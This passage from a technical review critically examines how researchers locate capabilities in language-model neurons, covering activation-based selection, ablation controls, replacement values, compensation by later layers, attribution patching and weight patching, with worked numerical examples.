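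The last part of the study compared each chat model with the base model it was fine-tuned from. For the same instruction, the Jaccard index between the sets of neurons selected in the two models was 0.51 to 0.62 for LLaMA, 0.38 to 0.43 for Mistral, and 0.44 to 0.59 for Qwen. The pattern of experts that Qwen used changed far less, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.94. Zhang, Gao and colleagues take the change in which neurons were most often active as further support for their selection. But fine-tuning changes weights throughout a model, so it would probably change the most active neurons under any selection rule. Linking the change to instruction following would require evidence that the newly selected neurons account for the improvement.

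SPARCOM's experiments measure activations without ablating any neurons, so they don't test the abstract's claim that these neurons play a "critical role" in carrying out instructions. The evidence supports a modest form of selectivity, in which the sets of frequently active neurons carry some information about an instruction's type.

### Letting the activations form the groups

The seven functions and six types are human categories, which may not match the divisions within the model. Yu and colleagues therefore grouped neurons and instructions jointly, without using the labels. They recorded neuron activations in three Qwen2.5 models on prompts from Infinity-Instruct, with 1,200 prompts for each of Xiao and colleagues' seven functions. Each group, or module, consists of a set of neurons $U_k$ and a set of prompts $S_k$, and a module is good if its neurons are unusually active on its own prompts.

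The algorithm starts from an ordinary clustering. It holds the groups of prompts fixed and moves each neuron in turn to the module where it most improves the overall objective. It then holds the groups of neurons fixed and does the same for the prompts. These two steps alternate until nothing moves. The objective is the product of two quantities. One is the average standardised activation over all pairs of a neuron and a prompt in the same module. The other rewards modules of similar size:

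$$B = \frac{K}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{1}{|U_k|\,|S_k|}}$$

Splitting ten neurons and ten prompts evenly between two modules, with five of each per module, gives $B = 25$. Putting nine neurons and nine prompts in one module and one of each in the other gives $B \approx 2$. The uneven split would score higher only if its average activation were more than twelve times that of the even split.

The method assigns every neuron to exactly one module, even if the neuron is equally active on everything, so the modules are disjoint by construction. The researcher also fixes the number of modules in advance, and $B$ favours modules of similar size. The method's setup therefore determines the modules' separation and number, and to some extent their sizes, although the paper's title includes the phrase "discovering decoupled function modules".

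Yu and colleagues present a heat map of ten modules in the 7B model, in which activations are high within modules and low between them. Since the algorithm chose the groups to make activation within modules high, some such pattern would appear even in random numbers. Repeating the procedure after shuffling each neuron's activations among the prompts would show how much of the pattern the grouping alone produces.

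Their other test is more independent. They described each prompt by its average activation in each module and trained a simple classifier to predict the prompt's function from those averages. With 15 modules in the 7B model, the classifier was right on 82.4 percent of new prompts, compared with 79.1 percent using modules from ordinary K-means clustering and 14 percent by guessing. The activations clearly contain information about the function, but this is weaker evidence about the modules' roles than the accuracy suggests, because in the benchmark of Ye and colleagues, a transformer with random weights did almost as well as a trained one on a similar test.

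Yu and colleagues gave a language model the prompts that most activated each module and asked what they had in common. In an example with five modules, the common features were assigning the model a role or task, short direct queries, text in languages other than English, creative writing, and competitive programming problems. Only the last two resemble capabilities, while the first three describe the form or language of the prompt. The neurons of a "direct queries" module in the 3B model were concentrated in layers 1 and 2, which also fits a response to surface form. Yu and colleagues did not ablate any module, so it is unknown whether a module's neurons are needed for the function it is named after.

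### Single facts and paired prompts

Huang, Liu and colleagues argue in *Capability Localization* (2025) that capabilities have their own neurons but single facts do not. They use attribution scores instead of activation magnitude, so their work tests the broader idea of localisation more than the activation method.

They had GPT-4o reword each of 1,000 facts four times, then applied three existing methods to GPT-J. They used gradients to look for individual "knowledge neurons", ROME's causal tracing to look for important layers, and a third method to look for a circuit, which is a chain of connected components. If a fact has a fixed place in the model, rewording it should not change that place much. The reported overlaps between rewordings were low, but the paper's introduction and body give different figures.

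| Method | Overlap in the introduction | Overlap in the body |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge neurons | 27.5% | 37.3% |
| Causal tracing of layers | 37.3% | 32.7% |
| Knowledge circuits | 32.7% | 7.2% |

A later table in the paper agrees with the body, so those figures are probably the intended ones. How low they are depends on the overlap expected by chance. The first method selects about 15 of GPT-J's 458,752 feedforward neurons per prompt, so two random sets would share about 0.003 percent of their members. The reported overlap of 37.3 percent is roughly ten thousand times higher. For the three most important of GPT-J's 28 layers, the overlap is 32.7 percent, only three times the roughly 11 percent expected by chance. The paper doesn't give the overlap between prompts about different facts. If that were also near 37 percent, the shared neurons would have little to do with the fact.

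A second experiment added random controls. Doubling the activations of a fact's knowledge neurons raised the probability of the correct answer in 85.1 percent of cases, compared with 72.3 percent for the same number of random neurons. Setting the knowledge neurons to zero lowered the probability in 72.4 percent of cases, compared with 82.6 percent for random neurons. The second result weakens the claim that the located neurons store the fact. However, the percentages record only the direction of each change, so a negligible drop counts the same as a complete loss of the answer, and the located neurons could still have much larger effects.

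Huang and colleagues also found that editing a fact worked about as well in other layers as in the one ROME identified, and that the circuits alone produced the right answer only 12.3 percent of the time. They conclude that individual knowledge cannot be localised, but the experiments support only the narrower conclusion that these three methods do not locate it reliably.

To separate a task from its content, Huang and colleagues then wrote 1,000 pairs of prompts such as "provides the correct answer for 1+1=?" and "programs Python code for 1+1=?". The design is sensible because the sum stays the same while the task changes. The two prompts in a pair shared 15.6 percent of their neurons, while all prompts that ask for an answer shared 7.3 percent and all prompts that ask for code shared 8.6 percent. They infer that neurons correspond to what prompts for the same capability have in common.

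The three numbers do not support this because they measure different things. According to the formula, 15.6 percent is an average over pairs of sets. The other two figures count only neurons that appear in the sets of all 1,000 prompts. The intersection of 1,000 sets can never be larger than the intersection of any two of them, and is usually much smaller.

Suppose that every set has 100 neurons, that the sets for the same sum in the two tasks share 16 neurons, and that 7 neurons appear for all the prompts asking for an answer. If two different sums within that task share 40 neurons on average, the task matters more than the sum, but if they share 10, the sum matters more. The reported numbers would be about the same in both cases. Taken at face value, they would even suggest that the sum matters more, since the highest overlap is between different tasks with the same sum.

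A fair comparison would use the average overlap between two prompts in all three cases: the same task with different sums, the same sum with different tasks, and different tasks with different sums. Some neurons appear for all 1,000 prompts of a task, which is still informative because none would be expected to if each prompt's neurons were selected independently. But those prompts also share their wording, and some of the neurons may appear for every prompt of the other task too.

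### "Commonality neurons" and what they do

Huang and colleagues' main result concerns whole datasets. They averaged each neuron's attribution score over a dataset and kept the neurons with extreme scores, which made up between 0.08 and 0.28 percent of all feedforward neurons. When they divided the maths dataset GSM8K into two parts and selected neurons on each, the two sets overlapped by 96.42 percent in Llama2-7B. Across three models and five datasets, the overlap ranged from 83.62 to 98.32 percent.

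They present this 96.42 percent overlap next to the 37.3 percent for single facts as evidence that capabilities can be localised and facts cannot. But the higher figure comes from comparing averages over hundreds of prompts, and the lower one from comparing individual prompts. Averaging removes much of the variation between prompts, and their appendix shows the overlap rising as they add data. The 96.42 percent shows that the selection is repeatable on GSM8K, but it would be just as repeatable if it picked out general neurons.

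Overlap between datasets is a better test of whether the neurons belong to a capability. GSM8K and a second maths dataset, MetaMath, shared 92 percent of their neurons, but MetaMath consists of reworked problems from GSM8K and another collection, so the two are hardly independent. The sentiment datasets Emotion and IMDB come from different kinds of text, tweets and film reviews, and shared only 43 percent, barely more than GSM8K shared with Emotion (40 percent) or IMDB (42 percent). If these neurons were specific to sentiment, the two sentiment datasets should share clearly more of them with each other than with GSM8K.

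Huang and colleagues then trained only the located neurons on the dataset used to find them and, separately, set those neurons to zero. The table gives the resulting changes in score for Llama2-7B, in percentage points.

| Intervention | GSM8K | MetaMath | Emotion | IMDB | Code25K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train GSM8K neurons | +25 | +22 | −4.1 | +10 | +12 |
| Train Emotion neurons | +24 | +25 | +26 | +35 | +12 |
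| Train Code25K neurons | 0 | 0 | −2.2 | −1.9 | +15 |
| Erase GSM8K neurons | 0 | 0 | −16 | −37 | −4.2 |
| Erase Emotion neurons | 0 | +0.05 | −14 | −36 | −5.8 |
| Erase Code25K neurons | 0 | +0.15 | −16 | −2.6 | −8 |

The erasures could not show any effect on maths, because the model's accuracy on GSM8K was already zero. On Emotion, erasing the GSM8K or Code25K neurons did slightly more damage than erasing the Emotion neurons. Erasing random neurons lowered the score by at most 0.25 points on any dataset, so the located neurons clearly affect the model's performance. But they are not specific to their dataset, as one would expect if many of them were general neurons. The programming neurons are a partial exception, since erasing them did the most damage on programming and little on IMDB.

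The gains from training have a similar problem. Training the Emotion neurons on sentiment data improved the maths scores as much as training the GSM8K neurons on maths did, probably because of the answer format. Huang and colleagues list multiple choice among the skills GSM8K requires, and once training had any substantial effect, Llama2-7B's accuracy on GSM8K was between 23 and 26 percent whichever neurons they trained. Guessing among four options would give 25 percent, so if the questions had four options, the model may have learned to name one of them without getting better at maths.

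In another condition, they set the located neurons to zero and trained all the others. After ten rounds of training, accuracy on Emotion was 49.99 percent, against 44.93 percent when they trained only the located neurons. On programming, training only the located neurons did better, scoring 55.68 against 46.48. For sentiment at least, the rest of the model could learn the task without the neurons that supposedly held the capability.

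### Similar activations as a guide to training data

Activation patterns can be useful even if they do not locate functions within a model. Fine-tuning on a small, well-chosen subset of an instruction dataset often works better than using all of it, and two recent methods choose that subset based on the activations the instructions produce in a model.

*Neuron-Aware Data Selection in Instruction Tuning for Large Language Models* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents NAIT, a method that starts from examples of a target capability, such as maths problems. NAIT records how activations change between the first and last token of each example and finds the main direction of this change in every layer. It then scores candidate instructions by how far their activations point in these directions and keeps the highest-scoring ones.

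LLaMA-2-7B averaged 37.20 on nine benchmarks after training on the 10 percent of Alpaca-GPT4's 52,002 instructions that NAIT scored highest, and 36.03 after training on all of them. The difference is 1.17 points, the reported gain of 3.24 percent. A random 10 percent gave 35.69, and SelectIT, which selects data by the model's uncertainty, gave 37.16, nearly the same as NAIT. Mistral-7B's average on five benchmarks rose from 33.98 to 41.43, but a random 10 percent reached 37.69, so about half of that gain came from using less data. Training LLaMA-2-7B on the lowest-scoring 10 percent gave an average of 28.27 on five benchmarks, compared with 34.04 for a random selection, so the scores do help identify useful data.

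*MADS* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) selects instructions for variety instead of for a target capability. For each token, it lists the neurons with activation values above 1 in five layers of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, treats each list as a pattern, and chooses instructions until every reasonably common pattern is covered. When several instructions contain the same pattern, it chooses the one with the most distinct patterns. Fine-tuning four larger models on the resulting 15 percent of Alpaca-GPT4 improved average performance by 2.5 percent over training on the whole dataset.

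Even if instructions that activate the "maths neurons" make good maths training data, the maths capability may not reside in those neurons. For selecting data, the activations only have to reflect some property of the text that makes it useful for training. They can do so whether or not the neurons contribute to the model's answers, just as a classifier can read a prompt's topic from neurons that the answer does not depend on. NAIT also does not single out a set of neurons, since its directions can give weight to every neuron in a layer.

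The property these methods select for also may not be specific to one capability. When NAIT selected data for different targets, 58.87 percent of the data was shared between them. Selecting for maths improved GSM8K scores by 1.9 points over random data, but it improved scores on TyDiQA, a multilingual question-answering test, by 2.4. Chen and colleagues report that NAIT tends to select instructions that involve logical reasoning or programming, and that such data improves a model's general abilities. MADS prefers instructions with many distinct patterns, which probably also favours long instructions, because each additional token can add patterns.

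Bai and colleagues found that instructions from the same domain share more patterns than instructions from different domains, and they give shared formatting as a likely reason. Of their code instructions, 60.4 percent contained marked blocks of code, and all their history questions had the same format, a source passage followed by multiple-choice answers. Code and history stood out most from the other domains, while maths, law and medicine, whose instructions were more varied in form or closer to ordinary prose, were harder to tell apart.

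The neuron patterns that guided selection in MADS came from a model with 3 billion parameters, while the fine-tuned models that benefited had 7, 8 or 13 billion. A neuron in the small model has no designated counterpart in the larger ones, so the gains cannot depend on training the particular neurons that formed the patterns.

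## Testing a selected set by switching it off

To test whether a model needs the neurons in a selected set, a researcher ablates them together and measures how much worse the model does. The researcher should measure this on the target task and several others, using prompts that were not used to select the neurons. The researcher then repeats the test with random sets of the same size, because removing any large group of neurons lowers performance somewhat.

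Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, express the comparison as a single number:

$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\text{accuracy with random set ablated} - \text{accuracy with selected set ablated}}{\text{accuracy of the intact model}}$$

If a model scores 80 percent intact, 76 percent with a random set switched off and 40 percent with the selected set switched off, necessity is 0.45. Li and Subramani selected components on 1,000 prompts per task, tested them on 200 other prompts, and drew the random components from outside the selected set.

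### A fair comparison

The random control neurons should match the selected ones in number within each layer. LAPE, the entropy score for language neurons, selects thousands of neurons in the second layer of LLaMA-2 70B, and their output feeds into 78 later layers. If the control neurons were spread evenly over the model, any extra damage from switching off the LAPE set might be due to its position rather than the particular neurons in it.

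Ablation tests should also control for activation size, because removing neurons with large activations tends to do more damage, whatever their role (*Calibrated concept profiles*, 2026). To control for this, *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) compared each autoencoder feature with five random features of similar activation magnitude. The same control works for neurons, and it shows whether a selection method does more than pick out highly active ones.

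One random set is not enough to compare a selected set against. *Calibrated concept profiles* compared the neuron sets for 16 concepts with up to 320 random sets each. A few random sets happened to include neurons that the model relied on heavily, and the spread of the results kept growing as more sets were added. With $n$ random sets, the smallest possible p-value is $1/(n+1)$, which is 0.5 for one set, 0.048 for 20 and 0.003 for 320. At the end of the model's training, switching off 8 of the 16 concept sets did more damage than switching off any of their 320 random sets.

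The performance measure must also be able to fall. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) tested GPT-2 small on arithmetic problems that it never answered correctly. Accuracy could not fall any further, as in Huang and colleagues' erasures on maths, but the log-probability of the correct answer could.

Errors in the code are another risk. The same study compared two implementations of what was meant to be the same ablation of attention heads. Their measured effects were almost uncorrelated (correlation 0.057), and their lists of the five most important heads had none in common. The faulty version came from existing code and changed the activations at the wrong point in the layer. A simple check for a feedforward neuron is that the intervention should change the layer's output by exactly the change in activation times $v_i$.

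### What to put in a neuron's place

Zero ablation sets each selected neuron's activation to zero. Mean ablation sets it to the neuron's average over some collection of text. Swapped-input ablation sets it to the value the neuron has on another prompt, usually one with a different answer. The average in mean ablation has to be taken over signed activations, not magnitudes. For example, a neuron that alternates between 3 and −3 has a mean activation of zero but a mean magnitude of 3.

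Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, place all three on one scale. They use pairs of prompts, such as a true and a false version of a statement. If a neuron's activation is $a$ on the prompt being tested and $a'$ on its partner, replacing it with $v$ amounts to a dose of

$$\lambda = \frac{2(m - v)}{a' - a}, \qquad m = \frac{a + a'}{2}$$

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron's activation unchanged, 0 removes the information about which of the two prompts the model was given, and −1 replaces the activation with its value on the other prompt. For example, a neuron might have an activation of 5 on the true statement, 3 on the false one, and an average of 1 over general text.

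| Replacement for the activation of 5 | New value | Dose |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 1 |
| Average over the two prompts | 4 | 0 |
| Value on the false statement | 3 | −1 |
| Average over general text | 1 | −3 |
| Zero | 0 | −4 |

Here zero ablation does much more than remove the distinction between true and false. It sets the neuron to a value it has on neither statement, and this unusual input may make later layers malfunction. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) makes the general point that zero is arbitrary, and that mean and swapped-input ablation usually keep a model closer to its normal activations.

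Mean ablation can miss a neuron's role because it removes only variation across the prompts used to compute the average. If a neuron activates at 3 on every maths prompt and 0.5 elsewhere, replacing the 3 with the neuron's average over maths prompts changes nothing, even if later layers use that value as a sign that the task is maths. Replacing it with an average over mixed text would remove the signal.

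Swapped-input ablation has the opposite problem, since it adds misleading information as well as removing the original. If the model answers "false" after a swap, this shows that the neuron can influence the answer, but the model might still have answered correctly without any information from it. The result also depends on the partner prompt. Swapping between "47 plus 38" and "47 plus 39" tests whether a neuron carries information about the second number, but would miss a neuron that detects addition.

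The choice of replacement value can greatly change the measured damage. In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024) replaced a random half of Mistral 7B's attention neurons, which are entries of the attention heads' outputs. Next-token accuracy fell from 60 percent to 50 percent with mean ablation, 48 percent with zero ablation, and between 18 and 27 percent with values taken from random or generated text. They suggest that ablation harms a model both by removing information and by adding noise, and the noise evidently did more harm in the last case.

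No replacement is always the mildest. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) found zero ablation too aggressive. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026), however, found it more stable than mean ablation in reward models, which score other models' answers. A result is more convincing if it holds for several replacements. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) applied all three replacements to the same neurons in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. Each time, replacing a domain's own neurons damaged performance in that domain more than replacing other domains' neurons did. Ji and colleagues likewise found that replacing each of their keystone neurons with a random neuron from the same layer and weight matrix was just as fatal as removing them.

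### How later layers compensate

Ablating a neuron may cause only a small drop even if the neuron contributed substantially, because other components can compensate. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that when they ablated one attention layer, another often made up for part of the loss. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which switches off random units during training and so might lead a model to develop backups. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found similar compensation when they ablated single attention heads in several models. The compensation was imperfect and noisy, and part of it came from a small number of feedforward neurons that normally erase the output of earlier components.

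Ahmad and colleagues argue that these components oppose the earlier component all the time, rather than switching on in response to damage, so removing that component also removes the opposition. If a neuron adds 4 to the correct answer's lead and a later neuron responds by subtracting 2, ablating the earlier neuron lowers the lead by only 2. The later neuron then appears to have repaired half the damage.

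To test this, they varied the dose. A backup that switches on would do nothing until the signal had fallen below some level, whereas a counterweight would respond in proportion:

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

$E$ is the later component's contribution to the correct answer, and $\gamma$ is negative for a counterweight. In four models classifying statements as true or false, 68 of 81 later components had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the contributions at intermediate doses fairly well. The 81 components all promote or suppress words for truth or falsity, so the share of counterweights among ordinary neurons may be quite different.

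If compensation works this way, ablation correctly measures a neuron's net effect in the intact model but understates its direct contribution. To separate the two, a researcher can ablate the neuron twice, first with all later components held at their original activations and then with those components free to respond.

Some neurons may be true backups for others, so neurons should be ablated together as well as singly. *Shannon observables* (Gutknecht, Rosas and colleagues, 2025) describes two extreme cases. If three sources carry identical information, it is lost only when all three are removed. If the answer depends on whether an odd number of three sources are on, no source is informative alone, but removing any one makes the answer unrecoverable. Neurons tested one at a time would all look dispensable in the first case and essential in the second.

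### Specific and general damage

To tell whether a set of neurons is specific to one capability, a researcher needs a damage matrix. Each row is an ablated set, each column is a tested task, and each entry is the drop in performance on that task when that set is ablated.

| Ablated set | Maths | Code | Summarising |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Maths neurons" | 30 | 4 | 2 |
| "Code neurons" | 25 | 28 | 24 |
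| "Summarising neurons" | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Random neurons | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The full matrix shows that removing the maths set mostly harms maths, while removing the code set harms every task. Testing each set only on its own task would miss this difference and make the two sets look about equally good. Removing the summarising set does no more damage than removing random neurons, so there is no sign that the model needs it.

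Li and Subramani summarise a column with a specificity gap, which is the drop on a task when they ablate its own set minus the average drop on that task when they ablate the other tasks' sets. Comparing within a column makes sense because some tasks are more fragile than others. But the code column has the largest gap in the example, $28 - (4 + 1)/2 = 25.5$ points, even though the code set is the general one. The same calculation along the code row gives $28 - (25 + 24)/2 = 3.5$ points. A task-specific set should have a large gap along both its column and its row.

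Li and Subramani ablated sets of whole attention heads and feedforward layers selected for different tasks. Removing another task's set did almost as much harm as removing the task's own. The average difference was only 0.7 points with one selection method and 5.4 with another.

An older dispute about image-recognition networks also depended on whether accuracy was measured overall or for each class. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos and colleagues (2018) measured how strongly each unit preferred one class of image. They found that this selectivity was a poor guide to how much the network's overall accuracy fell when they removed the unit. Many readers took this as evidence that selective units were unimportant. Zhou, Sun and colleagues replied the same year in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*. They agreed about overall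 accuracy, which hardly changes when a network with hundreds of classes gets much worse at one of them. But they found that removing a single unit could severely damage recognition of particular classes, and that selectivity helped predict which ones.

### How sets chosen by activation fare

In *CRANE*, Le and Li (2026) tested whether language neurons selected by activation are necessary for their language. In Llama-2-7B, they compared neuron sets chosen by LAPE with random sets and with sets chosen by relevance. Their relevance method distributes the model's output score backwards, layer by layer, among the neurons that produced it, then selects neurons whose relevance in one language is concentrated in a few large values. They zeroed the neurons in each set and gave the model multiple-choice tests in English (MMLU), Chinese (C-Eval) and Vietnamese (Belebele).

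Their specificity score combines two fractions. Let $\Delta$ be the drop in the target language, $\Delta_{\text{other}}$ the largest drop in any other language, and $S$ the intact model's accuracy in the target language, with improvements counted as zero:

$$P = \frac{\Delta}{\Delta + \Delta_{\text{other}}}, \qquad R = \frac{\Delta}{S}, \qquad \text{score} = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Switching off the relevance-based Vietnamese set lowered accuracy in Vietnamese by 14.9 points, from 37.2%, and in English by 10.6 points, the larger of the other two drops. So $P = 0.58$, $R = 0.40$ and the score is 0.47. The table gives all the drops in percentage points, with negative numbers for improvements.

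| Ablated set | English | Chinese | Vietnamese | Specificity score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAPE, English | 0.0 | 1.2 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| LAPE, Chinese | −0.1 | 0.6 | −0.6 | 0.034 |
| LAPE, Vietnamese | 0.3 | 0.9 | −1.1 | 0.000 |
| Relevance, English | 11.0 | 6.7 | 9.1 | 0.333 |
| Relevance, Chinese | 2.1 | 1.6 | 3.8 | 0.078 |
| Relevance, Vietnamese | 10.6 | 6.5 | 14.9 | 0.475 |
| Random, English set's size | 3.3 | 2.9 | 0.4 | 0.127 |
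| Random, Chinese set's size | 2.0 | 3.1 | 1.2 | 0.153 |
| Random, Vietnamese set's size | 0.9 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.060 |

Switching off the LAPE sets had almost no effect, and for every language it had less effect than switching off the random sets. On these tests, being selective by this measure clearly did not make neurons necessary. One possible reason is that LAPE avoids neurons that are active in every language, while a random set will include some of them.

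The relevance-based sets did far more damage, but the evidence that the damage was specific to each set's language is weak. The Chinese set scored below its random control and hurt Vietnamese more than Chinese. The English and Vietnamese sets damaged all three languages. Each question has four options, so guessing would give 25 percent accuracy, and it makes sense to measure damage as the share of accuracy above that level that was lost. By this measure, switching off the English set harmed English least, with losses of 53 percent in English, 69 percent in Chinese and 75 percent in Vietnamese. Only the Vietnamese set did the most damage to its own language.

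A set can also score highly by causing general damage. A set that reduced accuracy to zero in all three languages, as Ji and colleagues' keystone neurons did on several benchmarks, would score between 0.60 and 0.71, higher than any set in the table.

Le and Li also had GPT-4o grade the model's answers to open questions. On these, the relevance-based Chinese set scored 0.458 against 0.142 for the random set, so its poor result on the multiple-choice test may not be typical. But a random set the same size as the English set scored 0.441, which suggests that scores could vary widely between random sets. Le and Li do not report this variation. The LAPE sets again scored close to zero for Chinese and Vietnamese, and 0.106 for English.

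Activation did better in a study by Wang and colleagues, who ranked neurons for four image tasks in several ways and ablated the top 1 percent in two models. Their own method, HONES, first finds the attention heads a task depends on, then measures how much disrupting those heads weakens each neuron's push towards the correct answer. The table shows the average relative drop in performance on captioning, retrieval and answering questions about images. It leaves out the task of reading text in images because the paper prints identical figures for both models under all three activation scores, probably a copying error.

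| How the neurons were chosen | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Activation frequency | 6.8% | 6.6% |
| Mean activation | 6.7% | 10.9% |
| Entropy of activation | 5.4% | 1.3% |
| HONES | 18.2% | 22.2% |
| At random | 1.1% | 2.0% |

Neurons selected by mean activation matter more than random ones but much less than those selected by HONES. The advantage of HONES depends on the attention heads, since a version of HONES that used only each neuron's contribution to the correct answer did slightly worse than mean activation in both models. In Qwen, mean activation beat two established causal methods on questions about images. Switching off the neurons it selected caused a drop of 22.1 percent, compared with 19.4 and 20.1 percent for the other two methods.

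Of the three activation scores, entropy selected the neurons that did the least damage when switched off in both models, much as LAPE did in Le and Li's experiment. However, the size of a drop on the target task measures how much the task depends on the selected neurons, not whether they serve only that task. Wang and colleagues found that switching off HONES neurons shared by several tasks generally did more damage than switching off those unique to one, so HONES's lead may come partly from finding more general neurons.

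Comparing activations can still identify necessary neurons when the prompts differ in only one respect. Ahmad and colleagues first noticed the main neurons in their study because these neurons' activations separated true from false statements most sharply. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, swapping the activation of one such neuron removed 52.7 percent of the gap between the scores of the right and wrong verdicts. They then found the same neurons using only the weights.

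### Estimating the effect with attribution patching

Ablating a million neurons one at a time takes too long, so researchers often estimate the effects from gradients instead. Attribution patching uses two prompts, an original and an alternative with a different answer, and a measure $m$ of the model's performance, such as the correct answer's lead over the wrong one. The estimated loss from swapping neuron $i$'s activation is

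$$\text{score}_i = (a_{\text{original}} - a_{\text{alternative}}) \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial a_i}$$

The gradient $\partial m / \partial a_i$ is the rate at which $m$ changes as the activation increases. The table applies the formula to the three invented neurons from the earlier sections, with invented gradients.

| Neuron | Original activation | Alternative activation | Gradient | Score |
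|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9.0 | 8.8 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.1 | 2.0 | 1.60 |
| C | 3.0 | 2.0 | −0.5 | −0.50 |

Neuron A has by far the largest activation, but its estimated effect is almost zero because its activation barely changes between the prompts and $m$ hardly responds to it. Swapping B's activation should reduce the correct answer's lead by 1.6. Swapping C's should increase the lead by 0.5, so C works against the correct answer.

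The estimate assumes that $m$ changes linearly, which is often reasonable for small changes. Zhao, Jiang and Yoshinaga (2024), in *Neuron Empirical Gradient*, shifted the activations of randomly chosen neurons by up to 2 in either direction and recorded the probability of the correct word. The relationship was nearly linear for 92 to 97 percent of the neurons in four of the five large language models, but for only 65 percent in Qwen2.5-7B. Shifting many neurons at once or by larger amounts made predictions less accurate.

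A linear estimate fails badly where the response levels off. Suppose $m$ rises one-for-one with the activation up to 2 and then stays flat. At an activation of 3 the gradient is zero, so attribution patching predicts no effect, yet swapping in a value of 1 lowers $m$ by 1. Integrated gradients correct for this by averaging the gradient at several points between the two values. Here the gradient is 1 for half of the interval and 0 for the other half, so the estimated drop in $m$ is $(3 - 1) \times 0.5 = 1$, which is correct.

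*MIB*, a benchmark for localisation methods (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), tested how well these estimates work. For each method, it kept the components ranked highest, swapped the activations of everything else, and measured how far the model's behaviour departed from normal as the size of the kept set varied. On arithmetic in Llama-3.1-8B, random selection scored 0.75, where 0 is best. Attribution patching scored 0.28 when it ranked components and 0.18 with integrated gradients, but about 0.01 or less when it ranked the connections between components. On easy science questions, ranking components did barely better than random selection, scoring 0.69 and 0.67 with integrated gradients, compared with 0.74.

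Part of this difference comes from how the benchmark counts size, since keeping a component means keeping all its outgoing connections. The ranked components are mostly attention heads and whole feedforward layers, and MIB uses "neuron" to mean an entry of any hidden vector. The results therefore support attribution patching, especially for connections, but do not show how accurately it ranks individual feedforward neurons. The benchmark also tests whether the kept components are enough to produce the behaviour. A set can pass that test without being necessary if other components can take over when it is switched off.

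Even exact swaps, measured one connection at a time, did not always give the best results. On one task in Qwen2.5-0.5B they scored 0.49, while attribution patching with integrated gradients scored 0.02 or less (lower is better). Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have used too few examples for exact swaps, and that effects measured separately may not predict what happens when many parts change together. A set selected by attribution therefore still needs to be tested by ablating the whole set at once.

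### Neurons that hinder a task

Neurons like C are common. Zhao and colleagues found that raising the activation of a random neuron made the correct word less likely about half the time. If a set contains some neurons that help and others that hinder, the effects of removing them together can cancel, and the researcher may conclude that none of them matters.

*Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs* introduces NeuronLLM, which gives a model multiple-choice questions with the options in three different orders and uses integrated gradients to estimate how much each neuron raises or lowers the probability of the correct option. It then sets the activations of "good" neurons to zero and doubles those of "bad" ones to reduce performance, or does the reverse to improve it.

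Silencing good neurons and amplifying bad ones, 100 neurons in total, reduced LLaMA 2-7B's accuracy on four language tasks by an average of 51.4 percent relative to the intact model. Silencing good neurons alone reduced it by 42.1 percent, and amplifying bad ones alone by 44.6 percent. In the reverse direction, amplifying good neurons raised accuracy by 14.3 percent, silencing bad ones by 10.8 percent, and doing both by 16.7 percent. The figures for the combined interventions are somewhat inflated because the researchers tried several proportions of good to bad neurons and reported the best result.

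Silencing the 100 neurons with the highest activations had no more effect than silencing random ones. This counts against using activation magnitude to select neurons, although 100 neurons are only 0.03 percent of the total. Ji and colleagues did cause a collapse by removing keystone neurons. The results may differ because the keystone neurons included parts of the attention sublayers and were highly active on every prompt.

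NeuronLLM's good neurons may help the model handle the multiple-choice format more than the tasks themselves. After the strongest intervention, LLaMA 2-7B's accuracy was between 19 and 28 percent, about what guessing among four options would give. A model that could no longer match an answer to its letter would do equally badly. Intervening on 100 neurons selected for more than one task lowered accuracy by 38.5 percent on average, which fits this explanation. Testing the same neurons on questions that require a written answer would help show whether it is correct.

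### Where a signal starts and where it is carried

A set of neurons can be necessary for a capability either because it produces a signal or because it relays one that other neurons produce. Ablation does not distinguish these roles, since the capability fails either way. In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) separate them by comparing a base model with a version further trained to follow instructions. They copy one neuron's input weights and output vector from the trained version into the base model, without changing the prompt. If the base model's internal state moves towards that of the trained version, the copied weights probably hold part of what the training added. For comparison, they copy only the neuron's activation, which can also cause this shift if the neuron just relays a signal.

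For an instruction to write in capital letters, copying activations identified attention heads in the middle layers of Llama-3.2-3B, while copying weights identified feedforward neurons in early layers. Ablating a few of the heads sharply reduced performance, but restoring those heads alone in the base model recovered little of it. Restoring the early neurons recovered much more. The heads seem to gather and pass on a signal that the early neurons help to create. No single early neuron accounted for the behaviour, but removing a fairly small group of them could make it collapse abruptly.

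The method works only for capabilities that differ between two available versions of a model. It locates what changed in training, which may not be everything the capability needs. Sun and colleagues limited their analysis to six types of instruction for which they could find a reliable internal signal. Testing every neuron exactly took about 25 hours for the 3-billion-parameter model, while a gradient estimate took six seconds. In that model, 80 percent of the estimate's top 1,000 neurons were also on the exact list, but in a 13-billion-parameter model only 49 percent were.

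## Checking whether a different set would have served as well

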